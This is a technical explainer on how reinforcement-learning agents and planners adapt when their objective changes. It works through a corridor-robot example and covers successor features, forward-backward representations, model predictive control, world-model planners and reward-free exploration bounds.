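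A table with an entry for every pair of states soon becomes too large. A warehouse floor of 100 by 100 cells would need 100 million entries. Barreto and colleagues therefore predict amounts of the features in their weighted-sum reward, instead of arrivals in every state. Let φ(1), φ(2) and so on be the lists of feature values at each step, and let w be the list of weights. The reward for a step is then the dot product φ·w. The value of taking action a in state s and then following the policy is

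Q(s, a) = E[φ(1)·w + γφ(2)·w + γ²φ(3)·w + …]

The weights are the same at every step, so they can move outside the sum and the average:

Q(s, a) = E[φ(1) + γφ(2) + γ²φ(3) + …]·w = ψ(s, a)·w

The successor features ψ(s, a) are the expected discounted sums of each feature the policy will encounter after taking action a in state s. When the reward weights change, the agent can recompute each action's value with a single dot product.

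An agent can learn ψ much as it learns action values, with the features in place of the reward. After each move, it updates ψ toward the features it just observed plus γ times the stored ψ for the next state and the action its policy would take there.

The agent also needs the new weights, which it can estimate from the rewards it receives if nobody supplies them. One arrival in L is then enough to correct the values in all five cells, whereas Q-learning needs many episodes to propagate the change back along the corridor. But the robot would still have to reach R to find out that the reward there had risen.

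### Old behaviour under new rewards

Suppose the robot has two features, arrival at L and arrival at R, and has stored successor features only for the policy of always going left. At c5, these are (0.656, 0) for moving left and (0, 1) for moving right. With the original weights (4, 2), the values are 2.624 and 2, as before. With the new weights (1, 2), they become 0.656 and 2, so the robot should turn right.

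The first two columns of values below show the same calculation for every cell. The last two show the values if the robot has also stored successor features for always going right.

| Cell | Left, then always left | Right, then always left | Left, then always right | Right, then always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 1 | 0.81 | 1 | 1.312 |
| c2 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 1.181 | 1.458 |
| c3 | 0.81 | 0.656 | 1.312 | 1.62 |
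| c4 | 0.729 | 0.590 | 1.458 | 1.8 |
| c5 | 0.656 | 2 | 1.62 | 2 |

When only the "always left" policy is stored, every value is correct for that policy, but the action with the highest value changes only in c5. It doesn't change in c4 because the value of moving right is calculated as if the robot will turn around at c5 and walk back to L. The average return over the five starting cells rises from 0.82 to 1.09, well below the maximum of 1.64.

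If the robot now learned successor features for its slightly improved policy, it would turn right at c4 as well. Three more rounds would correct c3, c2 and c1. In each round, the robot has to predict again where its changed policy leads, using experience or a model, so much of the work of finding the new behaviour remains.

A second stored policy avoids this work. Barreto and colleagues' rule, generalised policy improvement, is to take the action with the highest value under any stored policy:

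π(s) = the action a that maximises maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a)·w

With both policies stored, a right move has the highest number in every row of the table, so the robot immediately acts optimally from every cell.

Barreto and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as each of the stored ones. If the stored values are off by up to ε, the new policy's value can fall below that of the best stored policy by at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

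Because the agent chooses again in each state, it can also behave in ways that none of its stored policies would. If the original rewards change sign, to −4 in L and −2 in R, both stored policies end in a penalty. At c3, the best option is to step left and then walk all the way to R, because delaying the penalty changes its discounted value from −1.62 to −1.312. The robot steps left to c2, where it chooses left again for the same reason. At c1, moving left would enter L, so it goes right. It then moves back and forth between c1 and c2 forever, as the best policy for these rewards does.

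The robot found this by comparing single moves, each followed by an old policy. This comparison won't always be enough, as the case with only "always left" stored shows. Barreto and colleagues bound the possible loss in terms of the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights for which the agent has stored an optimal policy. They suggest building a library of policies, adding one only when the new weights are far enough from those already covered.

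In one experiment, an agent moved through four rooms to a goal, collecting objects along the way. It faced 250 tasks in sequence, and the rewards for the three kinds of object changed with each task, every 20,000 steps. The agent with successor features earned more than twice the average return of one that reused old policies by another method. That second agent earned about twice as much as one using Q-learning.

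They also trained a simulated robot arm to reach four targets and tested it on eight others. As it practised each training target, it also improved on the others. However, its features were the distances to all twelve targets, so the designers had already given it a way to represent every test goal.

### Changed rewards and changed routes in people

Successor representations should cope better with new rewards than with new routes. If someone locks the door between c2 and c3 and the robot discovers this at c3, it can correct its predictions for c3, but its predictions for c5 will still include arriving at L. A planner that corrected the model's entry for moving left from c3 would take the locked door into account from every cell.

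Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, found this pattern in two experiments, where people adapted better to changed rewards than to changes in the sequence of events. A planner with an accurate model should adapt to both, while a learner that stores only action values should need to repeat the whole route before adapting to either.

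Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, ran a larger version with 520 people online. Participants first learned which of four paths through ten states gave the most reward. They then started partway along the paths, where the rewards or connections had changed. Finally, they chose again from the beginning, without being told whether they had chosen well.

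In one condition, a new reward appeared where people following the old best path would rarely have gone. A robot that always goes left faces a similar problem when R's reward rises. It can record the higher reward, but in nearly every cell it multiplies that reward by zero because it predicts that it won't reach R from there.

Neither standard planning, stored action values, nor a mixture of the two could explain people's choices. Musial and colleagues think people probably used something like a successor representation computed for a policy of random choices, but they could not rule out a planner that learns about rewards faster than about transitions.

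Predictions for random behaviour might be useful, as the corridor example shows. Suppose the robot stores successor features for a policy that chooses its direction by coin toss at every step. With the new weights of (1, 2), these features make the robot turn right in c3, c4 and c5, while those for "always left" make it turn right only in c5. From any cell, the coin-tossing policy sometimes reaches R, so none of its predictions for R are zero. But these predictions work less well for the original rewards, under which they would wrongly send the robot right from c4 and c5.

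Musial and colleagues expected heavier drinkers to rely more on successor representations than lighter drinkers, but found no difference. Both groups seemed to rely less on successor representations and more on stored action values in a virtual bar than in a virtual apartment.

These experiments also make the rat studies harder to interpret, because devaluing a food pellet changes only a reward. As Musial and colleagues point out, an animal with a successor representation could pass that test and appear fully goal-directed. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025) write in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* that it is still unclear how people learn these representations.

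### Turning a reward into a task vector

Generalised policy improvement has to search through its stored policies, and someone has to choose the features. Forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier proposed in 2021, avoid both. They belong to a field called zero-shot reinforcement learning. In *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) define the field's aim as producing good behaviour for a new reward function without further training, planning or much computation at run time.

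The method trains two networks and a policy on experience without task rewards. The policy takes a task vector z, a list of numbers that identifies one of many possible objectives. The forward network computes F(s, a, z), which summarises where the policy for z leads after action a in state s. The backward network computes B(x), which describes a state x as a possible destination. Training makes their dot product estimate how often the policy will arrive at x, relative to how common x is in the training data:

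F(s, a, z)·B(x) ≈ M(s, a, x)/ρ(x)

M is the expected discounted number of arrivals, as before, and ρ(x) is the proportion of the data in which x appears. To get an action's value, the agent multiplies the arrivals at each state by the reward there and adds up the results:

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, x)r(x) ≈ F(s, a, z)·Σ ρ(x)B(x)r(x)

The last sum is the average of B(x)r(x) over the training data. The method uses this average as the task vector:

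z = average of B(x)r(x)

The action's value is then F(s, a, z)·z. The vector z therefore both selects a policy and represents the reward used to judge that policy's actions. During training, the program draws many vectors and trains the policy to choose actions with high F·z for each one.

Suppose the corridor robot's data contain ten arrivals, one of them at L and one at R. A very simple backward network might give (1, 0) for L, (0, 1) for R and (0, 0) for every cell. With rewards of 4 at L and 2 at R, averaging reward times network output over the ten arrivals gives z = (0.4, 0.2). When L's reward falls to 1, z becomes (0.1, 0.2), and a well-trained policy given this vector goes right. From c3, its discounted count of arrivals at R is 0.81. Dividing by R's share of the data, 0.1, gives F = (0, 8.1). The value is therefore 8.1 × 0.2 = 1.62, which matches the discounted count times R's reward,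 0.81 × 2.

This resembles a goal-conditioned policy, but z can represent rewards spread over many states. A single destination is the special case in which only one state has a reward, so the average contains only that state's B.

A simpler version keeps predictions only for the behaviour that produced the training data, and improves on that behaviour once for each new reward. Di Ventura and colleagues point out that this can't guarantee the best policy, for the same reason that "always left" corrected only c5, but they cite good experimental results for it from Zheng and colleagues in 2026.

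### Humanoid controllers

Researchers call a policy trained for many possible rewards in this way a behavioural foundation model. Meta Motivo, from Meta, controls a simulated human body, and BFM-Zero controls the G1 humanoid robot. Both also use recordings of human movement in training, with an extra reward for moving similarly.

An engineer who wanted such a controller to walk forwards with its arms raised could write a formula that scores speed and hand height. A program would apply the formula to stored states, average the results into a task vector and pass it to the policy, without changing the networks.

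The averaged vector does not always select the best behaviour the controller has learned. Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, start from it and adjust it to increase the estimated return. They calculate this return from stored data, giving more weight to the states and actions that the policy for the adjusted vector would visit more often. These weights can be computed from the existing forward and backward networks, so nothing has to be retrained. Penalties keep the search close to the original vector and prevent a few examples from dominating the estimate.

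This search improved on the results of FB-CPR, the training method behind Meta Motivo, for a simulated humanoid. On a set of standard control tasks, the gains over other behavioural foundation models were largest for those that required long sequences of actions. But the search adds computation at run time, so Di Ventura and colleagues treat zero-shot learning as a matter of degree, where the strictest methods require only a task vector as input.

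*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares behavioural foundation models with meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on many tasks so that it can adapt to a new one after a few attempts. In a grid of 81 cells with a different reward in each, the meta-learning agent had to train on many rewards before it could handle unfamiliar ones. The behavioural foundation model adapted to unfamiliar rewards without any rewards in training, but it failed when the training data came from several grids with different arrangements of cells.

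They found a milder form of this problem with the G1, using a controller that built on BFM-Zero. The robot had to follow recorded human movements while wind and gravity varied. Average errors in joint position were:

| Training | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| No variation in wind or gravity | 117.2 | 194.7 |
| Varied wind and gravity | 132.7 | 151.6 |
| Varied, with a network that infers the conditions | 121.5 | 145.9 |

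Training under varied conditions made the controller more robust but less accurate in familiar ones, since it had to use movements that worked reasonably well in all of them. Inferring the current conditions recovered much of the lost accuracy. Like the locked door, wind and gravity affect where actions lead, so new reward weights alone can't correct for them.

### Rewards that the features cannot express

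The corridor robot has features only for arriving at L and R, so it can't represent a penalty of 5 for stepping onto the wet floor in c2. The best fit to the rewards leaves both weights unchanged, and the robot still crosses c2 on its way to L.

Barreto and colleagues note that any single reward function can be written as a weighted sum of features, since the reward itself can serve as a feature. But it is hard to choose features before knowing which rewards will matter. An agent can learn its features, but it keeps only the distinctions its training method favours.

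Forward-backward representations can in theory handle any reward function, but a network with a short task vector has to approximate. Di Ventura and colleagues measured the resulting errors in a grid world with 104 states, small enough to calculate every error exactly. Stored policies with successor features lost accuracy because their features could not express some rewards and because they had too few policies to choose from. Forward-backward representations had no error from rewards their features could not express, but they predicted less accurately where policies lead. The two methods had similar total errors.

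A longer feature vector let the stored-policy method express more rewards, but the same few policies then had to cover a wider range of tasks. In the forward-backward method, a longer vector allowed more detailed predictions, but they were harder to learn.

### Narrow data and missing rewards

A policy can't reliably choose actions that are missing from its training data. Jeen removed every leftward action from a dataset for a simple maze and trained a forward-backward agent to reach two goals. After a million learning steps it could reach neither, because it overestimated the values of the missing actions. A version trained to assign lower values to such actions reached both goals by combining movements that were in the data.

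In a related maze experiment, the agent's predicted values rose as the dataset became smaller and less varied, even though its actual returns were low. A high predicted value for a new objective is therefore not good evidence that the agent can achieve it. Collecting more data later may not fix the agent's poor performance without extensive further training. When Jeen continued training agents on a larger dataset, they did no better after 250,000 steps than new agents trained on it from scratch.

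The agent also needs data that identify the new objective. Calculating the usual task vector requires the reward for a large sample of states. A formula can easily supply these rewards if the objective is walking speed, but someone who wants the robot to "walk as if you were tired" might have to score thousands of poses by hand. Errors in the observations can also distort the task vector. Jeen found that adding noise to the backward network's inputs made the agent misidentify its task, even when the policy received accurate observations.

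An agent can instead estimate the task vector from the rewards it receives while acting. Grigsby and colleagues used one such method, OptiBFM, in their 81-cell grid, where the agent needed most of its six attempts to adapt.

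## How planning takes in a new objective

Successor features limit an agent to rewards that its features can express and to the policies it has stored. A planner with a model of single moves has neither restriction and can use any objective computable from the model's predictions.

### Model predictive control, step by step

Each round of model predictive control has five steps:

1. Propose some sequences of actions.
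2. Use the model to predict where each sequence leads.
3. Score the predicted outcomes by the current objective.
4. Carry out the first action of the best sequence.
5. Observe the new state and start again.

In this basic version, only the third step uses the objective. Moerland and colleagues credit Atkeson and Santamaria (1997) with first describing the reuse of a model with a changed reward function.

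Suppose the reward in room L has just fallen from 4 to 1, while the reward in room R is still 2. The corridor robot plans five moves ahead, which is enough to reach either room from any cell. From c1 there are 32 sequences of five moves. The 16 that begin with a left move enter L at once and score 1. Only one sequence reaches R, and it scores 2 × 0.9⁴ = 1.312. No other sequence scores higher, so the robot moves right.

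In the other cells, the best sequence that begins with a right move also beats the best one that begins with a left move:

| Cell | Best score, starting left | Best score, starting right |
|---|---|---|
| c1 | 1 | 1.312 |
| c2 | 0.9 | 1.458 |
| c3 | 1.312 | 1.62 |
| c4 | 1.458 | 1.8 |
| c5 | 1.62 | 2 |

The robot therefore goes right from all five cells as soon as someone enters the new number. With successor features for "always left" alone, it went right only at c5, because that method evaluated each move as if the robot would follow the old policy afterwards. The planner evaluates a move by the best sequence that could follow it. Even when the first move from c3 is left, the planner's value of 1.312 comes from turning round at c2 and walking to R.

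The same ten-entry model also works for objectives that the stored features could not handle. If the reward at L is 4 again but stepping onto the wet floor in c2 carries a penalty of 5, the route from c3 to L scores 3.24 − 5 = −1.76, so the robot goes to R, which scores 1.62. If the manager forbids c2, the planner can discard every sequence that enters it. If both rooms carry penalties, the robot finds sequences that stay in the corridor and score 0.

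The planner can't score anything its model leaves out, such as the time of day. Someone also has to give the planner the new objective. If R's reward rises to 10 and nobody updates the planner, it will still score R at 2 and keep going to L unless it discovers the change by exploring, as a policy would have to.

### Choosing which sequences to try

A robot arm can move by any distance in any direction, so it can't list every sequence. A common solution is model predictive path integral control, or MPPI. The planner starts with a rough sequence, adds random noise to make hundreds of variants, and predicts the outcome of each. It then averages the variants, giving each one a weight proportional to

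exp(−cost/λ)

Here the cost measures how badly the predicted outcome meets the objective, and λ sets how strongly the average favours the lowest-cost variants. If three variants have costs of 2, 2.1 and 3, and λ is 0.1, they get about 73%, 27% and almost none of the weight. A new objective changes the costs, and therefore the weights, but not the model.

The planner can carry out the first few actions of a sequence before it observes and plans again, as *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes. This takes less computation than replanning after every action, but it delays the planner's response to surprises.

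The simplest symbolic planners use no numerical scores. They describe the world in statements that are either true or false, such as "the robot is in c3" or "parcel 7 is in room L". For each action, a programmer lists the statements that must be true beforehand and the ones that the action changes. Moving left from c3, for example, requires the robot to be in c3 and the door to be open, and puts the robot in c2. The goal is a logical formula, such as "parcel 7 is in room L and the robot is in c3", and the planner searches for actions that make it true. To change the goal, the user writes another formula and keeps the action descriptions. But the formula can use only statements the programmer has provided. A user who wants the parcel to stay upright needs a statement about its orientation and a description of which actions tip it over.

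### A planner and learned policies on the same data

*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a planner with five learned policies. All six methods trained on the same recordings of a dot moving around two rooms with a door between them. The recordings contained 3 million moves and no rewards. In each test, the dot had 200 steps to reach a random point in the other room.

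Four of the policies take a goal as an input. The fifth, HILP, first learns an internal map on which the distance between two places reflects the number of steps between them. It then trains a policy to move in any given direction on that map.

The planner has two networks. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, z, and a predictor takes z and an action and estimates the next z. To reach a goal, the planner encodes a picture of the dot at the goal and looks for the actions with the lowest

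Cost = ‖z_goal − ẑ₁‖ + ‖z_goal − ẑ₂‖ + …

where ẑ₁, ẑ₂ and so on are the predictions for each step, and the bars denote distance. A new task requires a new cost but no change to either network.

The success rates show how much the ranking depends on the recordings:

| Method | Good recordings | Recordings that never pass through the door |
|---|---|---|
| HILP | 100% | 100% |
| HIQL | 96.4% | 26.3% |
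| GCIQL | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| CRL | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| GCBC | 86.0% | 8.4% |
| Planner | 79.6% | 34.4% |

With plentiful good data, the planner did worst. Sobal and colleagues suggest that it gains less from good trajectories because it learns only what actions do, while the other methods learn how to behave. The planner did better than the others when data were scarce, succeeding almost half the time after training on only a few thousand moves. It also beat the four goal-conditioned policies when the dot in the recordings had moved at random. A planner can still learn what each move does from random movement, even though such movement is a poor example of how to reach a distant goal.

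The new objective was for the first dot to stay away for 100 steps from a second dot, which chased it by the shortest path. Reversing the sign of the planner's cost made it seek distance from the pursuer's position. For HILP, the direction given to the policy was reversed. Neither method received any more training. The planner escaped more often and kept further away, even though HILP had been perfect at reaching goals and the planner had not.

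Sobal and colleagues left the four goal-conditioned policies out of this test because such policies can be told directly only to reach a place, not to avoid one. However, a separate program could have picked a point far from the pursuer at every step and given it to the policy as a goal. The experiment therefore shows that the planner adapted to the new objective with a change of sign, but it doesn't rule out that the other policies could have avoided the pursuer with the help of such a program.

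The planner's clearest advantage came in unfamiliar mazes. Each maze was a small grid of walls and open cells, which the agent saw from above. On a single fixed maze, every method succeeded at least 97% of the time. When Sobal and colleagues trained on several mazes and tested on new ones, the planner did best, and it coped even after training on only five. The other methods failed more often as the new mazes became less like the training mazes.

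New walls change the surroundings, not the objective, so this result concerns a different kind of adaptation. The planner probably coped because its model had learned that walls stop movement, a local rule it could apply to any wall in the picture. A policy has to learn how the whole arrangement of walls affects the route. The local rule would not have helped the planner with a locked door that looked open.

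All of this took place in simple simulated navigation, and Sobal and colleagues say that the findings may not carry over to physical robots.

### From pictures of goals to written instructions

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applied a similar design to real robot arms. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), its encoder learned from over a million hours of internet video, and the model then learned what actions do from only 62 hours of unlabelled robot recordings. The developers tested it on arms in two laboratories without collecting data from those arms or training on the tasks. Average success rates ranged from 25% to 100% across seven tests.

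The user gives this planner its objective as a picture. Picking up an object and placing it elsewhere takes three pictures: the gripper holding the object, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The planner works towards each picture in turn. Someone therefore has to divide the job into stages and produce an image of each result before it exists.

*World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) lets the user write an instruction instead. A vision-language model, a general network that reads images and text, proposes actions. A separate world model predicts the results as short videos, which the vision-language model then evaluates.

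In each round, the vision-language model uses views from several cameras to propose simple actions: move, rotate, grasp or release. For a move, it marks the target in each camera view, and a program combines the marks into a position in space. The world model then generates a video of the movement. This first stage corrects large mistakes. If the video shows the gripper hitting the rim of a basket, for example, the vision-language model proposes a higher position.

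In the second stage, the planner compares small variations, such as positions slightly to the left, right, front and back. The world model generates a video for each, the vision-language model ranks them, and the robot carries out the best. When a learned grasping policy is available, the video also shows what that policy would do next from each position, so the planner can choose one from which the grasp is likely to work.

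The world model receives drawings of the arm instead of raw motor commands. A program calculates where the arm's joints will be and draws them as a skeleton, and the model predicts the rest of the scene around it. The drawings helped the model predict the effects of movements it had not seen in training.

A new instruction changes what the vision-language model proposes and how it ranks the videos. The world model stays the same because it never receives the instruction.

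### What the robot experiments compared

Zhang and colleagues tested four kinds of change. The first combined two familiar tasks into a longer one, such as putting two different mugs on two plates. The second moved the objects to new places. The third set two new simulated tasks, and the fourth set two on a real arm, with no demonstrations of either. Average success rates were:

| Method | Combined tasks | New layout | New tasks, simulated | New tasks, real arm |
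|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 9.6% | 1.7% | 10% | 0% |
| DreamSteer | 20% | 10.7% | 18% | 5% |
| Same planner without videos | 42% | 37.7% | 40% | 10% |
| World Action Planner | 72% | 82% | 78% | 65% |

π0.5 is the vision-language-action model that ignored many new instructions in LIBERO-PRO. Here it succeeded on 95.8% of the separate tasks it had trained on. In combinations that required picking up a second object, it usually finished the first part and then stopped moving, even though another program gave it the second instruction at the right time. Its demonstrations had never shown the movement from the end of one task to the start of the next.

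DreamSteer also uses a world model, but it chooses mainly among actions that π0.5 suggests. If all of those actions reach for the wrong place, ranking them by the new objective helps little. DreamSteer's low scores show that the old policy can still limit a planner by supplying the action sequences it considers.

The system in the third row had the same vision-language model, grasping policy and controller, but carried out its proposals without generating videos to predict the results. On combined tasks, it scored 32.4 points more than π0.5, and adding the videos gained another 30. About half of the advantage over π0.5 therefore came from a general model that could understand the instruction and propose suitable actions. On the real arm, the videos mattered far more, raising success from 10% to 65%.

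The real tasks were to put a green can and a purple can into a basket. Zhang and colleagues first let the vision-language model try the green can ten times without predictions. It failed every time, either hitting the rim or dropping the can outside. They then trained the world model further on these ten failures. After that, the full planner succeeded in 14 of 20 trials with the green can and 12 of 20 with the purple can, which had not appeared in the further training.

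A policy trained by imitation can't learn the right placement from ten failures, since it would copy the mistakes. A model can learn from those failures to predict what happens when a can hits a rim, but the planner still needs the instruction to rate that outcome as undesirable.

There were only two real tasks, both involving cans and the same basket, so 65% is a rough estimate of how well the planner would do on other tasks. The layout test changed the surroundings rather than the instruction, so the evidence about new objectives comes mainly from the combined and new tasks.

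The planner's search method also mattered. Zhang and colleagues compared World Action Planner with an earlier method that generates candidates with random noise, and gave the earlier method a perfect simulator instead of a learned model. The earlier method succeeded on 46% of combined tasks with 16 candidates, while World Action Planner succeeded on 72% with six imagined ones. Random variants often repeated the same collision, whereas the vision-language model could identify the problem in one video and correct it.

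### Many tasks with the same dynamics

Zhang and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why planning might transfer better than imitation. In the corridor, a robot that observes that going left from c3 leads to c2 can use that fact for all six other destinations. An imitator that sees an expert go left from c3 towards L learns what to do at c3 when the goal is L, but not necessarily when the goal is R.

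In the paper's first theorem, the tasks share the same states, actions and transition probabilities but have different rewards. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, C the number of tasks and H the number of steps in an episode. An imitator and a planner each get K training episodes. The imitator sees expert actions but no rewards. The planner explores for itself, never sees an expert, and can calculate the reward for any task.

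Leaving out constants and logarithms, the planner's loss on every task is at most about

√(H⁵S²A/K)

This expression does not contain C, so adding tasks does not increase it. For any imitator, however, there is a set of tasks on which its average loss is at least

(H/e) × (1 − 1/A) × min(1, (S − 1)/(K/C + 1))

where e is about 2.718. K/C is the average number of demonstrations per task, so more tasks leave fewer demonstrations for each.

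In an environment with 11 states, two actions and episodes of ten steps, where each step can earn at most 1, the most an agent can earn per episode is 10. With 1,000 demonstrations, the imitator's average loss is at least 0.18 for 10 tasks, 1.67 for 100 tasks and 1.84 for 1,000 tasks, where this bound levels off.

The planner's guarantee is weak in the same example. It says nothing useful until K exceeds about H³S²A, or 242,000 episodes. The imitator's bound also falls faster as K grows, in proportion to 1/K rather than 1/√K. Zhang and colleagues calculate that planning needs less data only when the number of tasks is greater than about

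H⁴SA/ε

where ε is the acceptable loss. For ε = 1, that is 220,000 tasks in this tiny environment. With few tasks, they consider imitation the better choice.

The proof of the imitator's bound uses an extreme case in which the agent never leaves its starting state and the best action is chosen at random for each task, independently of the others. Knowing the dynamics would not help the imitator in this case. Real tasks usually have more in common. A demonstration of putting a red cup on a shelf also shows how to grasp a blue one, so an imitator can often do better than this worst case.

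The theorem holds only if the planner can score unfamiliar tasks. If it had to learn the reward for each task separately, with nothing in common between them, it would face the same lower bound as the imitator. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that their theorem does not show planning to be better when both learners have the same information. In their robot, the vision-language model provides the scoring by judging from a video whether the can is in the basket.

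The second theorem assumes that neither learner is given the rewards, but that rewards in every task follow the same simple rule, based on known features of the state, action and task. The planner can then learn this rule from some tasks and apply it to others. A policy may need a much more complicated rule, because the best action can switch back and forth many times as the task changes gradually.

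The corridor is a mild example of this difference. Lowering the reward in L only requires the planner to change one number. The best action switches at a different reward in each cell, so a policy that takes the reward as an input has to represent all five switches. The theorem shows that some restricted policies can't represent enough switches, however much data they are trained on. A large neural network might be able to represent them all, but it would have to learn them.

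### Getting ready for any reward

The planner's half of the first theorem comes from *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020), which studies how much an agent must explore without rewards before it can plan well for whatever reward function someone later gives it.

For every state and step, their algorithm gives the agent a temporary reward for reaching that state at that step, and learns policies for doing so. The agent then follows a random mixture of these policies and estimates the transition probabilities by counting the transitions it observes. When it is given a real reward function, the agent plans with these estimates and needs no further experience. The guarantee covers any number of reward functions, including ones chosen after seeing the data.

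The algorithm can ignore states that no policy is likely to reach. If even the policy best at reaching a state gets there only once in a million episodes, the reward there hardly affects the average return. Room R was not such a state, because a policy that goes right reaches it every time, even though the old policy hardly ever did. Exploration for its own sake would have found R easily.

Preparing for any reward takes more data than learning one task. In Jin and colleagues' analysis, the number of episodes needed grows with the square of the number of states, but only linearly when the agent knows the reward from the start. This is because a single reward function gives each possible next state one value, and the agent only needs to estimate the average of those values after each action. To prepare for any reward, it has to estimate the probability of every next state.

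Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, settled how much data is necessary when the transition probabilities can differ from one step of an episode to the next. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of episodes is

- H³SA/ε² for one known reward function
- H³S²A/ε² for any reward function

The ratio is S, so on the warehouse floor of 10 by 10 cells, being ready for any reward would take roughly as much exploration as learning 100 tasks separately from scratch. Exploring for every reward in advance therefore takes less exploration in total if the objective will change more than about 100 times. These are worst-case figures. In the five-cell corridor, where moves never fail, the robot has to try each of its ten moves only once.

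The better bound also makes Zhang and colleagues' comparison more favourable to planning. With H³ in place of H⁵, the planner starts to need less data at about H²SA/ε tasks. In the example with 11 states, this threshold falls from 220,000 tasks to 2,200.

A designer can avoid most of the extra exploration by naming the possible objectives beforehand. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that, for a limited set of reward functions and a small enough ε, the amount of data needed again grows with S, as it does for one reward. Ridel and Cohen extend this to larger values of ε. The agent still explores without seeing any rewards, but it only has to prepare for the ones in the set.

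These results rely on counting states in a table, which a robot with a camera could not do. *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* (Walker, Vértes and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea with neural networks. The agents first sought out unfamiliar situations without task rewards, then trained on a task. One type of agent planned using a version of MuZero, and the other used Q-learning.

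In Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements, the agents had a million steps to learn the new reward. They received an overall score based on how often they reached each achievement:

| How the agent explored | How it learned the task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| With planning | With planning | 16.4 |
| With planning | Q-learning | 8.8 |
| Q-learning | With planning | 6.2 |
| Q-learning | Q-learning | 6.7 |
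| No exploration phase | With planning | 4.4 |

The agent that planned in both phases did best by a wide margin. Both its model and the policy it had learned while exploring contributed, since removing either before the second phase lowered performance. A habit of visiting unfamiliar places is evidently a better starting point for new tasks than the corridor robot's habit of going left.

The benefit was smaller when the surroundings changed along with the objective. In Meta-World, where the test tasks included unfamiliar objects, the planning agent did only slightly better than one trained from scratch, and the lead lasted for about the first 20 million of 85 million frames. Walker and colleagues suspect that predicting the arm's motion was not enough without also predicting how the objects would respond.

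All of these agents trained on the new reward before the final comparison, so the experiment measures how fast they learned, not whether they could adapt immediately. MuZero's networks also predict rewards and values, and they have to relearn both when the reward changes.

### The running cost

Searching again before every action takes time. For a 200-step episode in Sobal and colleagues' two-room environment, the planner took 13.44 seconds (0.067 seconds per step) and one of the goal-conditioned policies took 0.12 seconds, so the planner was about 100 times slower. It tried 500 action sequences at a time. If each one ran for 16 steps, the length the model was trained to predict, a single decision would take 8,000 predictions.

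Planning takes longer when the predictions are more detailed. *From Generation to Simulation* reports that the robot version of V-JEPA 2, which predicts compact lists of numbers as Sobal and colleagues' planner does, takes about 16 seconds to choose an action. Generating full images takes about four minutes under comparable conditions.

World Action Planner generates images and takes about 17 seconds to produce one second of video. Correcting a proposal takes around 30 seconds, including the vision-language model's reasoning, and comparing small variations can take two to three minutes. The robot therefore plans only at the start of each part of a task. This is acceptable for putting a can in a basket, as long as the basket stays in place.

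Developers can also use the model to train a policy. Zhu describes this as an alternative to planning from scratch at every decision, with the policy practising in the model as a simulator. After a change of objective, the agent could train on the new reward in simulation instead of through slow and possibly dangerous real experience. Sobal and colleagues suggest training a policy to copy the planner's choices where speed matters. This policy would be fast, but the developer would have to retrain it after every change of objective unless it took the objective as an input.

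## When a planner fails to follow the new objective

The planning robot adapted when the reward in room L was cut because it had an accurate model of single moves, looked far enough ahead to reach either room, and scored every outcome with the current rewards. Many practical planners lack at least one of these, and some then do worse than a robot that keeps its old policy.

### Outdated values

Many planners, like AlphaZero, search a few steps ahead and use a stored value function to estimate the rest. Suppose the corridor robot looks one move ahead using the new rewards, but scores the cell it would reach using its old values, from when the reward in L was 4. At c1, moving left scores 1. Moving right scores 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24, because the old value of c2 is still based on a reward of 4 in L, so the robot goes right. In the other four cells neither score has changed, so it still goes left.

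Wherever it starts, this robot ends up shuttling between c1 and c2 and never enters a room. It earns 0, whereas the old policy would have averaged 0.82.

Looking further ahead helps only slowly. With a five-move search from c1, the robot finds the route to R, worth 1.312, but it scores pacing for five moves and ending in c2 higher, at 0.9⁵ × 3.6 = 2.126. It chooses the route to R only if it looks at least 11 moves ahead, because discounting then makes the outdated values small enough.

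Recomputing the values takes much less work. If the robot sets them all to zero and uses its model to update every cell, five passes along the corridor are enough to make them correct. This is easy with five cells, but a planner that stores its values in a neural network has to retrain the network, including for places it has not visited since the change.

### A model that assumes the old policy

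Some models predict several steps at once. A two-step model takes the current state and one action and predicts where the agent will be two moves later. The second action is not an input, so the prediction depends on whatever the agent usually did next.

Suppose the corridor robot learned such a model while always going left. When it tried moving right from c4, it reached c5 and then turned back, so the model predicts that moving right from c4 leads to c4. Even with the correct rewards and recomputed values, the planner finds no way from c4 to R. It chooses correctly only at c5, where a right move enters R at once. Its average return is 1.09, the same as with successor features for "always left" alone, and for the same reason.

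This problem is easy to miss because every prediction was accurate in training. The predictions become wrong only when the agent behaves differently, which is what a new objective requires.

### The LoCA test

In *The LoCA Regret* (2020), van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues introduced a test that exposes both problems. LoCA stands for Local Change Adaptation. The environment has two end states, T1 and T2, with the same rewards as rooms L and R: T1 pays 4 at first and 1 later, while T2 always pays 2. Around T1 is a zone that the agent can enter but not leave. The test has three phases:

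1. The agent trains with the original rewards, starting from anywhere.
2. T1's reward falls to 1 without any announcement, and the agent starts every episode inside the zone. It can discover the pay cut but sees nothing of the rest of the environment.
3. The agent trains with the new rewards, starting from anywhere.

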